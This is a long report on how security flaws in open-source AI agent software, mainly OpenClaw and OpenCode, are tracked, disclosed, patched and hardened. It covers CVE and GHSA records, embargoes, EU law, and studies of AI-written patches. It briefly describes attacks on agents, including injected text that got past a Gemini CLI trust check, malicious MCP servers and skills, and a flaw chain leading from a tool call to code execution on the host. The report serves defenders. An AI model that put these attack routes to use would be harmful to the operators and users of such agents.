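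An installation running an old version is not necessarily vulnerable to all three flaws. Techzine describes one as a flaw in the macOS app and another as an escape from the Docker sandbox. The first did not affect Linux servers, and the second mattered only where the operator had turned the sandbox on. The third, CVE-2026-25253, could leak the gateway's token even from an installation that no scan could find. A scan can therefore overcount the installations vulnerable to the first two flaws and undercount those vulnerable to the third.

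### Confirmed exploitation

The clearest evidence of attacks on open-source agent software concerns Langflow. CISA added CVE-2026-33017 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 25 March 2026 and gave federal agencies until 8 April to fix it or stop using the program, according to GCVE. The flaw let people build public workflows and insert code into them without logging in. Version 1.9.0 is the first outside the affected range. Because attackers needed neither an account nor help from a user, the flaw was probably more attractive to them than one that required existing access.

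CISA has also listed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM, because attackers are actively exploiting it, according to TheNote's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog*. Many developers use LiteLLM to connect their programs to different companies' models, though it is not an agent itself. The flaw was an SQL injection, a well-known type of mistake that lets an attacker interfere with a program's database queries.

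The evidence of exploitation is less specific for OpenClaw. SecurityWeek's February report of attacks on older versions did not identify a particular CVE. OpenCVE showed no KEV listing for CVE-2026-33579, and Action1's *CVE-2026-33579* found no verified exploitation. CISA's June assessment of CVE-2026-53838 also recorded none. The Reddit post about CVE-2026-33579 had nevertheless told OpenClaw users they had probably been hacked. Several participants in the later discussion objected that the post showed, at most, that many installations were vulnerable.

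Attackers may have exploited a flaw even if it has no KEV entry. Many OpenClaw installations belong to individuals, who may not notice an attack or know where to report it. KEV also lists only vulnerabilities with a CVE number. Attackers have published hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw, which usually have no CVE number because they do not need a flaw in the program. An operator who used KEV alone to set priorities would get no warning about them.

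## Identifiers, disclosure and silent fixes

Few operators check a project's security page every week, so most rely on a scanner or automatic alert service that looks up their software in a database of known flaws. If the maintainers record a flaw in a database that the tool doesn't check, these operators get no alert and don't know to respond.

### GHSA and CVE

A flaw in an open-source project can have up to three public records:

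| Record | Who publishes it | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory on the project's own GitHub page | The maintainers | People who check that page |
| Entry in the GitHub Advisory Database | GitHub | Developers who use GitHub's alerts |
| CVE record | An authorised numbering body | Users of most company scanners |

Maintainers can publish an advisory with a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) number without asking anyone outside the project. To get a CVE number, they have to apply to a CVE Numbering Authority, one of the organisations allowed to assign them, then supply data in a set format and wait. Gooding (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* that many projects therefore publish only a GHSA and request a CVE later or never. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* explains that the company is itself a numbering authority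 and offers the service free to any maintainer on its platform, so money isn't the obstacle.

Most companies' security tools identify flaws by CVE number, so they can miss one that has only a GHSA. On 31 March, for example, OpenClaw disclosed a flaw that let attackers get around its limit on password guesses. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026) dates the CVE record to 23 April. For the 23 days in between, a scanner that read only CVEs could not have reported the flaw, although version 2026.3.31 already contained the fix.

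GitHub's Dependabot tool warns developers whose projects depend on a vulnerable package, but only after GitHub has reviewed the advisory. It doesn't warn someone who has installed OpenClaw on a laptop, because it checks the dependencies of projects on GitHub rather than installed programs.

### VulnCheck's request for 170 advisories

OpenClaw published more than 200 advisories within about three weeks of becoming popular in early 2026, and many had no CVE. VulnCheck, a CVE numbering authority, told a CVE working group that it was calling "DIBS" on 170 of them. Numbering authorities use this informal signal to tell each other they plan to examine a flaw and may assign it a number. VulnCheck said customers had asked about the flaws and it wanted them to have CVEs before attackers started exploiting the flaws.

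VulnCheck had already written to two OpenClaw maintainers. One didn't answer, and the other replied, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." MITRE, which helps run the CVE programme, then rejected VulnCheck's mass request. It said DIBS was for identifying a particular vulnerability that met the programme's criteria, not for marking a whole supplier as "hot". VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format.

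MITRE had a reasonable point, since some of OpenClaw's advisories are duplicates. But the maintainers had already published all 170, so most probably described real flaws. MITRE's refusal left companies that track only CVEs without a record of those flaws.

The refusal applied only to the bulk request, and VulnCheck kept assigning numbers individually. Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer, had used OpenClaw to build an automatic tracker of the project's advisories. *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), in a copy from 11 March, lists 81 CVE records, 46 of them published on 5 March. It names the assigner for only eleven: VulnCheck for six, GitHub for four and MITRE for one. VulnCheck published the password-guessing record in April and was still adding records of OpenClaw flaws in June, as GCVE's *CVE-2026-53832* (2026) shows. It isn't clear how many of the original 170 received a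 number.

### Are CVEs still needed?

Josh Bressers of the software security company Anchore thought MITRE was being "overly pedantic" when someone had offered to do the work. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, asked why anyone needed a CVE when a GHSA was already public and documented. He argued for treating several sources as equals instead of depending on one central catalogue. Leonardo Lanzi, who heads the Italian incident response team GARR-CERT, added that relying on one catalogue creates a single point of failure.

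Some official bodies already work the way Dulaunoy proposes. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, cites OpenClaw flaws by GHSA number in *WID-SEC-W-2026-1005* (2026). Bressers agrees that this is probably the long-term direction and says the more mature security teams regularly use identifiers other than CVEs. But he objects on practical grounds that many organisations still ignore anything without a CVE, and their operators are exposed now.

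Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory on their project's page, but an outside authority can assign a CVE even if they don't want one, as VulnCheck did for OpenClaw. Neither side in Gooding's account raised this advantage of CVEs. If a project publishes nothing, a CVE may be the only formal record available to its users. OpenClaw needed CVEs less because its advisories were detailed and public, but CVEs still helped anyone whose scanner couldn't read GHSAs.

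### GitHub's review backlog

Relying on GHSAs would work better if GitHub reviewed them promptly. Gooding cites two studies that seem to show a very large review backlog, though most of the records in them have little to do with projects such as OpenClaw.

In the older study, *A Glimpse of Vulnerability Disclosure Behaviors and Practices Using GitHub Projects*, Ayala, Tung and Garcia counted 213,594 unreviewed advisories on 14 April 2024. They estimated that GitHub would need about 95 years to clear the queue, based on an earlier count of 201,687 from November 2023. The estimate assumes that no more advisories arrive and that GitHub reviews 5.89 a day, the average in their sample. GitHub's own figures show 4,857 reviews in 2023, or about 13 a day, which would reduce the estimate to roughly 42 years.

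Most of these records will never need a full review, so even 42 years would be misleading. GitHub copies them automatically from the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, which covers all kinds of software. GitHub says a curator has already looked at most of them and found that they affect no package in the programming ecosystems it supports.

*Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) covers 288,604 advisories up to 21 August 2025. GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of them, or 8.2 per cent. All 265,041 unreviewed records came from the NVD rather than from a project's own page.

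GitHub could still have had project advisories waiting for review. These advisories seem to enter the database only when GitHub reviews them, so any still in the queue are missing from it rather than marked "unreviewed". On 11 March, Gamblin's tracker listed about 45 OpenClaw advisories that were not yet in the database, alongside 158 that were.

Before the 2026 surge, the wait for GitHub's review was usually short. Segal and colleagues found that, for advisories published after June 2022, GitHub reviewed half of the projects' own within about 11 hours and 95 per cent within five days. It reviewed 78 per cent of those from NVD records within five days. These figures cover only advisories that GitHub reviewed.

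The researchers also modelled the process as a queue. In the model, an average of 3.413 advisories a day become ready for review, and GitHub can review 3.433. The average wait after the release of a patch is then:

1 ÷ (3.433 − 3.413) = 50 days

Advisories wait about 160 days longer on average if they go through the NVD first. The averages are high because a few advisories wait for years. The model's queue has almost no spare capacity, so it would grow without limit if arrivals rose by only 0.6 per cent. The researchers chose the model's numbers to match past waiting times, so those numbers don't measure how much work GitHub's staff could do. But the model shows how a busy queue can suddenly get much longer.

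The real increase in 2026 was far larger. Between January and May, advisories on projects' own pages rose from about 650 a week to more than 5,000, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). GitHub reviewed a record 1,560 in May, over five times its usual monthly number, and still fell behind. From mid-April, reviews took about a week, and later many took several weeks. GitHub has given its curators AI research tools but refuses to skip their checks, because wrong entries would send false alerts to everyone who relies on the database.

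*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) counted 10,492 reviewed advisories from 2026 as of 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. OpenClaw accounted for 629, more than any other project. The average delay for most recent advisories was about 19 days, down from 35 days for those published between July 2022 and August 2025. The shorter delay seems to contradict GitHub's account, but a snapshot of reviewed advisories leaves out those still waiting for review, which probably makes the recent delay look shorter than it was.

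### Old names and wrong version numbers

Even a reviewed record is useful only if a tool can match it to the installed program. GitHub says its alerts depend on the exact package name in the registry people install the software from. If an advisory gives a different name, affected users may never get an alert.

Some records still use one of OpenClaw's earlier names. Four of the 81 CVE records in the March tracker list the product as "clawdbot". A fifth, for the leaked-token flaw CVE-2026-25253, has the new product name but the old package name. Anyone who searches only for "openclaw" could miss some of these flaws.

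The affected versions listed in a CVE record can also be wrong. According to its description, CVE-2026-26328, a flaw in the iMessage allowlist, affects versions before 2026.2.14. But the field that scanners read lists only "clawdbot" versions up to 2026.1.24-3, so a scanner could miss the flaw in later versions released as OpenClaw. The record for CVE-2026-28481 lists the affected versions as those below 0, which includes no versions, although its description lists them as 2026.1.30 and earlier.

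These errors also distort totals. The tracker lists 81 published CVEs under a heading that gives the number as 11. The heading seems to count only advisories that linked back to their CVE. For example, the tracker shows no CVE for GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78, the abbreviated-options flaw, although CVE-2026-28363 cites that advisory. A reader who trusted the smaller figure would conclude that 147 of the 158 advisories in GitHub's database lacked a CVE, far more than actually do.

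An accurate count of advisories can still mislead if it doesn't show which flaws have fixes. Researchers told Gamblin that people could mistake his advisory counts for counts of unpatched flaws, so he added the first fixed version to each entry.

### The OpenCode silent fix

A silent fix is one that developers release without telling users it removes a vulnerability. Users who install every update are protected anyway, but those who update only after a security warning stay exposed because they don't get one.

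*Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) describes a vulnerability in OpenCode, a terminal coding agent. OpenCode can use outside tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, some of which ask the user to sign in through a web page. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security found that a malicious server could use this step to run code on the user's computer.

The flaw came from how OpenCode opened the sign-in page on Windows, including in Windows Subsystem for Linux. A third-party component passed the page's address to PowerShell without quoting it properly, so PowerShell could treat part of the address as a command. Pillar says the flaw affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

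Pillar reported the flaw privately through GitHub at the end of August, with full instructions for reproducing it. By Pillar's account, OpenCode's developer, Anomaly, confirmed receipt about a month later but said that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model". Anomaly released a fix in version 1.18.33 on 28 September, without an advisory or a CVE. Pillar published its findings on 19 October, so scanners had no record of the flaw for the three weeks after the fix.

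Version 1.18.33 checks the type of address it is opening, but Pillar says this isn't enough, because an ordinary-looking web address can still contain a command. According to Pillar, the crucial fix is an update to the component, which now quotes addresses correctly. Pillar also advises developers not to pass untrusted addresses through a shell at all.

Anomaly's answer may explain why it didn't announce the change. If its threat model excludes malicious servers, the report did not describe a vulnerability, and the change was hardening that needed no advisory. OpenClaw makes a similar exception for installed plugins, but those run inside the gateway by design, while a remote MCP server runs on someone else's machine. Developers who connect to one can reasonably expect that signing in won't let it run code on their own computers. Anomaly could have told Windows users to update without changing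 its threat model.

The frequency of silent fixes is hard to measure because a successful one leaves no public record. Ayala and colleagues found in 2023 that 63.5 per cent of 2,555 projects with known vulnerabilities displayed no advisories on their own pages. This shows that an empty security page is weak evidence of safe software, but it doesn't measure silent fixes, because those vulnerabilities were public elsewhere.

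### Do embargoes still work?

Secrecy can also protect users if it is temporary. In an embargo, the people who know about a flaw agree to keep it secret until a fix is ready. Some projects stay quiet for a few days after the fix. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes how Linux developers tell a closed list of security engineers why a bug is dangerous, then fix it in public without mentioning the danger. Hyunwoo Kim did this in spring 2026 after finding that the fixes for a flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient. Somebody else noticed his change, realised why it mattered and disclosed the flaw publicly, which ended the embargo.

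Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain OCaml, argues that AI has made this kind of secrecy much less useful. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he reports that a website received probes for a flaw about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion. He had thought a week or two was a reasonable time to take over a release. According to a passage in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), his own agents could also find the exploit from a rough idea of the problem. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports his conclusion that open-source projects need to patch and release faster.

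Bachmeyer (2026) argues in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that a flaw may stop being secret even before a patch exists. He cites a flaw that several groups using language models reported while the first report was still under embargo. An attacker with a similar model could find it too and would not report it. He therefore recommends that projects refuse embargoes for flaws found with a language model and fix them in public as quickly as possible.

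Embargoes also take work. Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large projects that already limit embargoes to 90 days, writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that their processes are "bursting at the seams".

There is still little evidence for Madhavapeddy's claim. Automated programs constantly probe websites for common mistakes, so one burst of probes could be a coincidence. His experiment with his own agents is more convincing, although he could tell when they had found the right flaw, which an attacker starting from a rumour might not be able to do.

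Fixing vulnerabilities quickly also carries risks. May (2026) warns in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that a simple patch can look good but hide a serious security problem. He gives the example of a 2006 change to OpenSSL in Debian, a version of Linux, that removed seemingly unnecessary code. The change made encryption keys generated on those systems easy to guess, and nobody noticed for almost two years.

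Some long embargoes still hold, at least until shortly before the fix. The security company Wiz used AI models to help find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. According to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August and patched versions came out on 21 October, 58 days later. PHP's developers did not acknowledge the report for the first four weeks, so they could probably have shortened the embargo without hurrying the fix. A video also helped outsiders develop working attacks faster.

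Madhavapeddy's evidence mainly shows that publishing a patch before releasing the version that contains it is dangerous. Projects can avoid this by preparing the patch in private and publishing it together with the new version and the advisory. GitHub provides temporary private copies of a project's code for this purpose. Bachmeyer's argument applies to the private stage, but it is a better case for a short embargo than for no embargo. If a project discusses a flaw openly from the first day, attackers can learn about it before users have a safe version to install.

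### Reporting duties in EU law

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, takes some of these decisions away from developers whose products are on the European market. Under Article 14, which applies from 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation;
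- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or another remedy is available.

The reports go to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, and the final report on these is due a month after the 72-hour notification. In both cases they must inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

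A company that gives its software away can still be a manufacturer if it does so as part of a commercial activity. The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation could fit that description. Under Article 24, stewards must have a written cybersecurity policy. They must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that they are involved in developing the software, and severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for its development. They can't be fined for breaking the Act. Article 24 isn't among the provisions that apply early, so on a literal reading stewards' duties begin on 11 December 2027.

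These reporting duties would not have prevented the OpenCode silent fix unless attackers had been exploiting the flaw, and Poireault's article mentions no such attacks. A more relevant duty takes effect on 11 December 2027. Once an update is available, manufacturers will have to publish information about the vulnerabilities it fixes, including which products are affected, how severe the flaws are and what users should do. In justified cases they may delay this, but only until users have had a chance to install the update. A company could still argue, as Anomaly did, that the problem lies outside its threat model.

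## Repair: from a single patch to a class of bugs

Maintainers who have accepted a report can repair the flaw in three ways:

- close the one route that the report describes;
- correct every place in the code where developers made the same mistake;
- change the design so that developers can't easily make the mistake again.

OpenClaw's first two patches for scripts rewritten after approval covered only particular kinds of script. The third was broader and made OpenClaw refuse a command unless it can identify exactly one script file. OpenClaw should now also refuse commands that run scripts in ways nobody anticipated.

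A narrow fix is quick to write and test, which matters if attackers may already know about the flaw. But the published patch shows attackers what kind of mistake to look for in the rest of the code. Trail of Bits (2026) therefore advises developers to fix the broken invariant, a rule that should always hold, and not just the reported bug. For the display-name flaw in the Nextcloud Talk adapter, the invariant might be that allowlist checks use only permanent IDs. A developer who started from that rule would probably have corrected the check on rooms along with the check on people.

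The size of a patch is a poor guide to how much it repairs. The Nextcloud Talk fix only removed the option of matching by display name, so that code no longer needs maintenance. The fix for unsafe container settings added 691 lines and deleted 6. Operators need to mount folders in containers, so the developers couldn't remove the feature and had to write rules about which folders are dangerous. Those rules need tests, and somebody has to update them when a new dangerous location is discovered.

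Narrow fixes are also less effective when an attacker can combine flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three flaws, none rated critical, that together led from a model's tool call to running code on the host without authentication. Fixing any one of them breaks that chain but leaves the other two available for a different one. The researchers argue that this will keep happening while each part of OpenClaw makes its own decisions about trust.

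### One mistake in fifteen adapters

OpenClaw's 15 channel adapters needed separate repairs because each had its own code for authorising senders. A patch for Telegram did not fix Nextcloud Talk, and the author of a new adapter could have made the same mistake. The project had a common allowlist file, but this was not enough while each adapter still authorised senders in its own way.

If the adapters shared this code, developers could fix a faulty comparison once for all 15. A new mistake in the shared code would affect every service at once, but that risk is usually worth accepting because reviewers can concentrate on one short piece of code instead of 15.

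The project has done something like this for files with its fs-safe library, which gives the main program, plugins and related services the same file functions. A plugin can write inside its own workspace, and the library blocks writes that would end up outside it. This works only if developers use the library, and a plugin that is allowed to run shell commands can avoid it. OpenClaw wants ClawHub to count avoiding the library against a plugin, but not to treat it as proof of malice.

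In May, the developers were also moving conversations, scheduled tasks and plugin data out of loose files and into a database. Code that doesn't open a file can't follow a malicious link to the wrong one, so the change removes the path mistake from that part of the program. Database code can have its own bugs, including the SQL injection that attackers exploited in LiteLLM, but developers have well-tested ways to prevent them.

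### Turning an advisory into a scanning rule

Some code will always sit outside the shared components, so OpenClaw also uses OpenGrep, a program that looks for patterns in source code, to find repeats of old mistakes. After patching a flaw, a maintainer can write a rule that describes the faulty pattern. For example, a rule for the display-name flaw might flag any code that compares a display name with an allowlist.

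OpenClaw had 148 such rules in May 2026, each tied to an advisory, another report or a finding from code review. They run automatically on proposed changes, so a developer who reintroduces a known mistake should get a warning before the change enters the main code. The rules are also meant to catch close variants of each mistake. Maintainers have to start a scan of the whole program by hand, so a variant in old code may go unnoticed until they do or until somebody edits that code.

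OpenClaw had published 535 advisories by the end of April, but the number of rules doesn't show how many of them are covered. One rule can cover several advisories, and some mistakes have no recognisable pattern. A missing permission check is especially hard to describe in a rule, because the rule has to detect the absence of code.

OpenClaw's post calls a noisy rule "worse than no rule", because it teaches developers to ignore the warnings. The problem grows quickly with the number of rules. Suppose each of the 148 rules wrongly flagged one proposed change in a hundred, independently of the others. The share of harmless changes with at least one false warning would be:

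1 − 0.99¹⁴⁸ ≈ 77%

If each rule were wrong only once in a thousand changes, the share would fall to about 14 per cent. A large collection therefore needs very precise rules, and precise rules miss more variants. OpenClaw partly makes up for this with CodeQL, which analyses code behaviour in more depth but is slower and takes more work to keep free of false alarms.

### From patch to installed update

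Before releasing a patch, maintainers need to know that it hasn't broken anything else. OpenClaw now automatically tests every proposed change by running complete agent tasks, which previously required someone's laptop to be free. These tests can catch problems that testing only the patched function would miss, such as a stricter sender check that also blocks legitimate messages.

The project has sometimes knowingly accepted this kind of damage. In his post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger writes that security fixes took features away from ordinary users and that the project "shipped fast even when fast hurt". To protect people who share an agent, some fixes removed behaviour that was safe for one person on one machine. He doesn't list the lost features or count the complaints, so it is hard to judge whether slower fixes would have been better. But an operator whose set-up breaks after one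 security update has a reason to put off the next, which can leave more serious flaws unrepaired.

Migration tools reduce this problem by converting old settings. In February, for instance, the developers renamed the settings for direct messages on Slack and Discord. The old names still worked, and a repair tool called "doctor" could convert them, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). Renamed settings are easy to convert because the tool can preserve their meaning exactly. But when the old setting was itself the flaw, as with Telegram usernames, no tool can determine with certainty what the operator intended.

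A long-term-support (LTS) version receives repairs but few or no new features. OpenClaw had one by September 2026, numbered 2026.7.33. Operators can use it to get security fixes without the thousands of other changes in version 2026.8.1.

A long-term support (LTS) version is safe only if developers keep backporting fixes, which means copying them from newer versions. They have to adapt each fix to older code, check whether it depends on other changes, and test it again. This work easily falls behind. For example, according to Trail of Bits, version 5.10 of the Linux kernel lacked fixes for about 2,000 known CVEs in September, although newer versions had them. The much more recent version 6.18 lacked 337. These counts are rough and don't show how many of the flaws an attacker could use.

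Trail of Bits now has OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, find and adapt missing fixes, and its engineers review the results. A simple backport takes about 30 minutes of human attention and a harder one about three hours, not counting regression tests or the maintainers' review. By 29 October, the project had helped get fixes for 149 CVEs into stable kernel releases. OpenClaw's LTS version is much younger than these kernels, so its backlog should be smaller, but the gap between it and the main program will widen if the main program keeps changing at its present speed.

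### The FLAWED study of AI-written patches

AI now finds flaws faster than people can repair them, so many projects would like it to write the patches as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password manager company 1Password tested how well this works. "F.L.A.W.E.D" stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects".

The study used six serious flaws in open-source software, one each in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker Apache ActiveMQ, the programming library Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. The Gemini CLI flaw, which had the maximum severity score of 10.0, let injected text get past a trust check and run code. All six flaws became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. Each official fix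 required substantial changes in several places, so the study measures performance on hard repairs and can't show how often AI would succeed at simple ones, such as deleting a comparison.

The two models were ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both under their suppliers' special access programmes for security work. They worked in three modes: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator's feedback, and free exploration. Nine different prompts for each flaw varied the instructions and the quality of the information, and some gave the wrong cause or the wrong remedy. With 20 attempts for each combination, the total was:

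6 flaws × 2 models × 3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 attempts = 6,480 patches

The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and made no erroneous change to how the program behaves. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

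| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, with no other material change | 26.0% |
| Flaw fixed, but other behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Flaw not fixed, new vulnerability added, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67 per cent. The rate varied considerably between flaws, so 26 per cent is not a reliable forecast for any particular program.

More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, for example, an unsafe component evaluated text that could come from a user. The sound repair was to replace that component with a restricted one, but both models often blocked certain characters before the text reached it. Their patches stopped the demonstrated attack, though another input might still get through. OpenClaw's early command filters had a similar weakness because they relied on analysing a command's text.

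The share of clean fixes rose to 31 per cent with correct guidance on the cause and remedy, and fell to 15 per cent with incorrect guidance. This matters for OpenClaw because reports under its security policy should include advice on a remedy, and a coding agent may follow that advice even if it is wrong. Someone should therefore check the report's explanation of the cause before asking a model for a patch.

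flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile review of the study, quotes an earlier version of the figures, with fix rates of 65.0 per cent with correct guidance and 15.2 per cent with wrong guidance. The 65 per cent probably includes patches that also changed other behaviour. If so, the wrong-guidance figure should also be higher than 1Password's 15 per cent for clean fixes, but it is nearly the same. Wrong guidance does a lot of harm in both versions, but they differ on how much correct guidance helps.

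### How far to trust the grades

The main weakness of the study is that the two models that wrote the patches also graded them. Both models graded each patch, the one that wrote it doing so without its earlier context, and the researchers averaged the two grades. According to flyingpenguin, the paper reports that these grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9 per cent of the time.

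The kernel developers' first fix for the Linux flaw contained a small error, which they corrected in their next change, but the graders used the uncorrected version as their model answer. Of the 783 patches for this flaw, 248 repeated the error, and the graders noticed it in only 24. The study reports that 4.5 per cent of all patches, or about 274, added a new vulnerability. Including the 224 missed ones would raise that to about 8 per cent.

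flyingpenguin concludes that the study is disinformation. That goes too far, since the researchers found these grading errors themselves and described them in the paper. Both of the errors it examines in detail also made the AI patches look better than they were. In the other case, the graders passed many Chrome patches that had moved the flaw to a different place instead of removing it. Correcting these errors would strengthen the study's warning, although nobody knows which way the remaining errors point.

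A fairer complaint is that the study didn't have human developers attempt the same six repairs with the same information. The kernel error suggests that people would have made mistakes too. Without that comparison, the study can show that unattended AI patches are unreliable, but not that they are worse than a hurried maintainer's.

Such patches are still tempting because they are cheap. One attempt, including automatic validation, cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. If both models had achieved the average success rate of one clean patch in four, each clean patch would have cost roughly $8 to $11. Paying an expert to identify the clean patches costs more.

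### Patches that maintainers accepted

Trail of Bits replied that 1Password's benchmark misrepresents AI patching. Its evidence comes from its consulting work and from Patch the Planet, which it runs with OpenAI, so it has a commercial interest in defending AI patching. By the autumn, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues and written patches for 679 of them. Maintainers had merged 472 of those patches, and the other 207 were still open.

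These figures show that maintainers find many such patches useful. However, the merged and open patches add up to all 679, so any that maintainers rejected must be missing or counted in some other way, and 472 out of 679 is therefore not a success rate. One maintainer wrote that the patches "only needed minor tweaks on our side", but Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish.

A later review is more informative because it looked for damage after the merge. Trail of Bits checked more than 130 merged patches by its own engineers and confirmed 21 regressions (changes that broke something that had worked before), or about 16 per 100 patches, even though an expert and a maintainer had approved each patch. Sixteen of the regressions affected the program's functions, four affected building or testing, and one affected speed. None broke a security protection.

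The real number could be higher. AI agents searched for possible regressions, tested the program before and after each patch, and passed the results to an engineer. One run produced 58 candidates, 21 of which were real. Different runs turned up different candidates.

In the FLAWED study, by comparison, about 44 per cent of the patches that fixed the flaw also wrongly changed other behaviour. Expert review may explain the lower rate in Patch the Planet, but the two groups of patches differ in too many ways to measure its effect. 1Password chose difficult flaws and graded every attempt, while Trail of Bits counted only patches that had already passed two rounds of human selection, and many of those were probably simpler.

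Both sides agree that automatic tests can't replace this review. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study of ordinary programming by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to criticism, so current ones may do better, but the result still shows that tests miss much of what maintainers care about.

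Better tests can at least narrow what people have to review. Trail of Bits now runs the same demonstration exploit three times. It has to succeed on the original code, fail on the patched code, and succeed again once the patch is removed. The last run helps rule out an unrelated change as the reason the attack stopped. Google's *From finding to fixing* describes a similar process. Google tests each AI-written patch in isolation and, during the trial phase, has an engineer review it before a maintainer sees it. On current evidence, projects can use AI to draft patches, but a person who knows the code should decide whether to merge them.

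### The Trail of Bits audit of OpenClaw

Trail of Bits also audited OpenClaw as part of Patch the Planet. The results appear in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account from September. Engineers searched the code with Codex and reviewed its findings. They filed 27 private advisories, which contained 24 confirmed vulnerabilities: 2 of high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS fix all the "actionable" issues, so others may remain.

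Several mistakes kept recurring:

- Limits on a user's permissions got lost when one request led the agent through several steps.
- The same thing had more than one internal name, and parts of the program treated the names inconsistently.
- A security check examined one resource or action, and the program then used another.
- Long-running tasks could keep access that an operator had since withdrawn.

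Most of these are familiar. The device-approval flaw, CVE-2026-33579, also arose because one part of the program didn't pass on the caller's rights, and mismatches between a check and an action caused many of the command and file flaws. The problem with withdrawn access matters more in agents than in most programs, because an agent may work on one task for hours. If OpenClaw checks permission only at the start, removing someone's access doesn't stop work already under way. Checking again before each sensitive step fixes this.

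It is tempting to read the absence of critical flaws as proof that OpenClaw has become safer. Only 14 of the 535 advisories published through April were critical, however, or about 2.6 per cent. If that rate had stayed the same and each flaw were independent, the chance of finding no critical ones among 24 would be:

(1 − 14/535)²⁴ ≈ 53%

The result would therefore have been quite likely even without any improvement.

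The audit's low share of high-severity flaws is more encouraging. They made up 8 per cent of its findings, while 10 of the 15 flaws AISLE reported in February were high or critical. The difference is probably too large to be chance, but it might reflect different standards for rating severity. Trail of Bits reassesses severity before it reports a flaw, while a high rating benefits researchers who want credit for an advisory.

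The auditors also examined a very different program from the one that volunteers searched in February, because the project had merged thousands of changes since then. They had stronger AI tools as well, which makes the lack of severe findings somewhat more reassuring. But the result depends on how long they looked and at which parts. Patch the Planet normally gives a project one engineer for a week, and if OpenClaw received no more than that, much of its code probably got little attention.

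The audit is therefore modest evidence that the most dangerous flaws have become harder to find. It is stronger evidence that the underlying mistakes remain after hundreds of individual repairs, since the auditors still found them after six months of patches, shared libraries and scanning rules. One team could test for improvement directly by spending the same time on a February release and a current one, with the same tools and severity scale.

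## Hardening: limiting what the agent can reach and do

Trail of Bits found 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw after months of repairs, so operators should assume that others remain. Hardening limits the harm that an undiscovered flaw or a manipulated model can do. It has four aims:

- removing code that an installation doesn't need, so nobody can exploit it;
- limiting the agent's reach, meaning the files, machines and networks it can get to;
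- limiting its authority, meaning what its accounts and permissions let it do there;
- recording what it did.

Reach and authority are separate. An agent that can connect to a mail server has reach, but if its credential permits only reading, it has no authority to send or delete mail.

### Removing code

A program's attack surface is the part an attacker can reach. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, argues that developers learn nothing about other vulnerabilities by fixing one. Closing off unneeded code makes every flaw in it harder to exploit, including undiscovered ones.

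Rohlf's team at Anthropic had the company's Claude models look for such code in 25 widely used open-source projects. In October 2026 it reported 493 issues of three kinds:

- code that outsiders can reach under the default settings, although no default feature needs it;
- combinations of settings that weaken a protection;
- complex or sensitive code that runs before the relevant security check.

Eleven of the projects restrict their features to logged-in users, but all eleven had code that people could reach without logging in, which the developers hadn't intended. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning*, notes that, according to Anthropic, these findings weren't immediately exploitable on their own. The total of 493 therefore counts openings worth closing, most of which may not be vulnerabilities.

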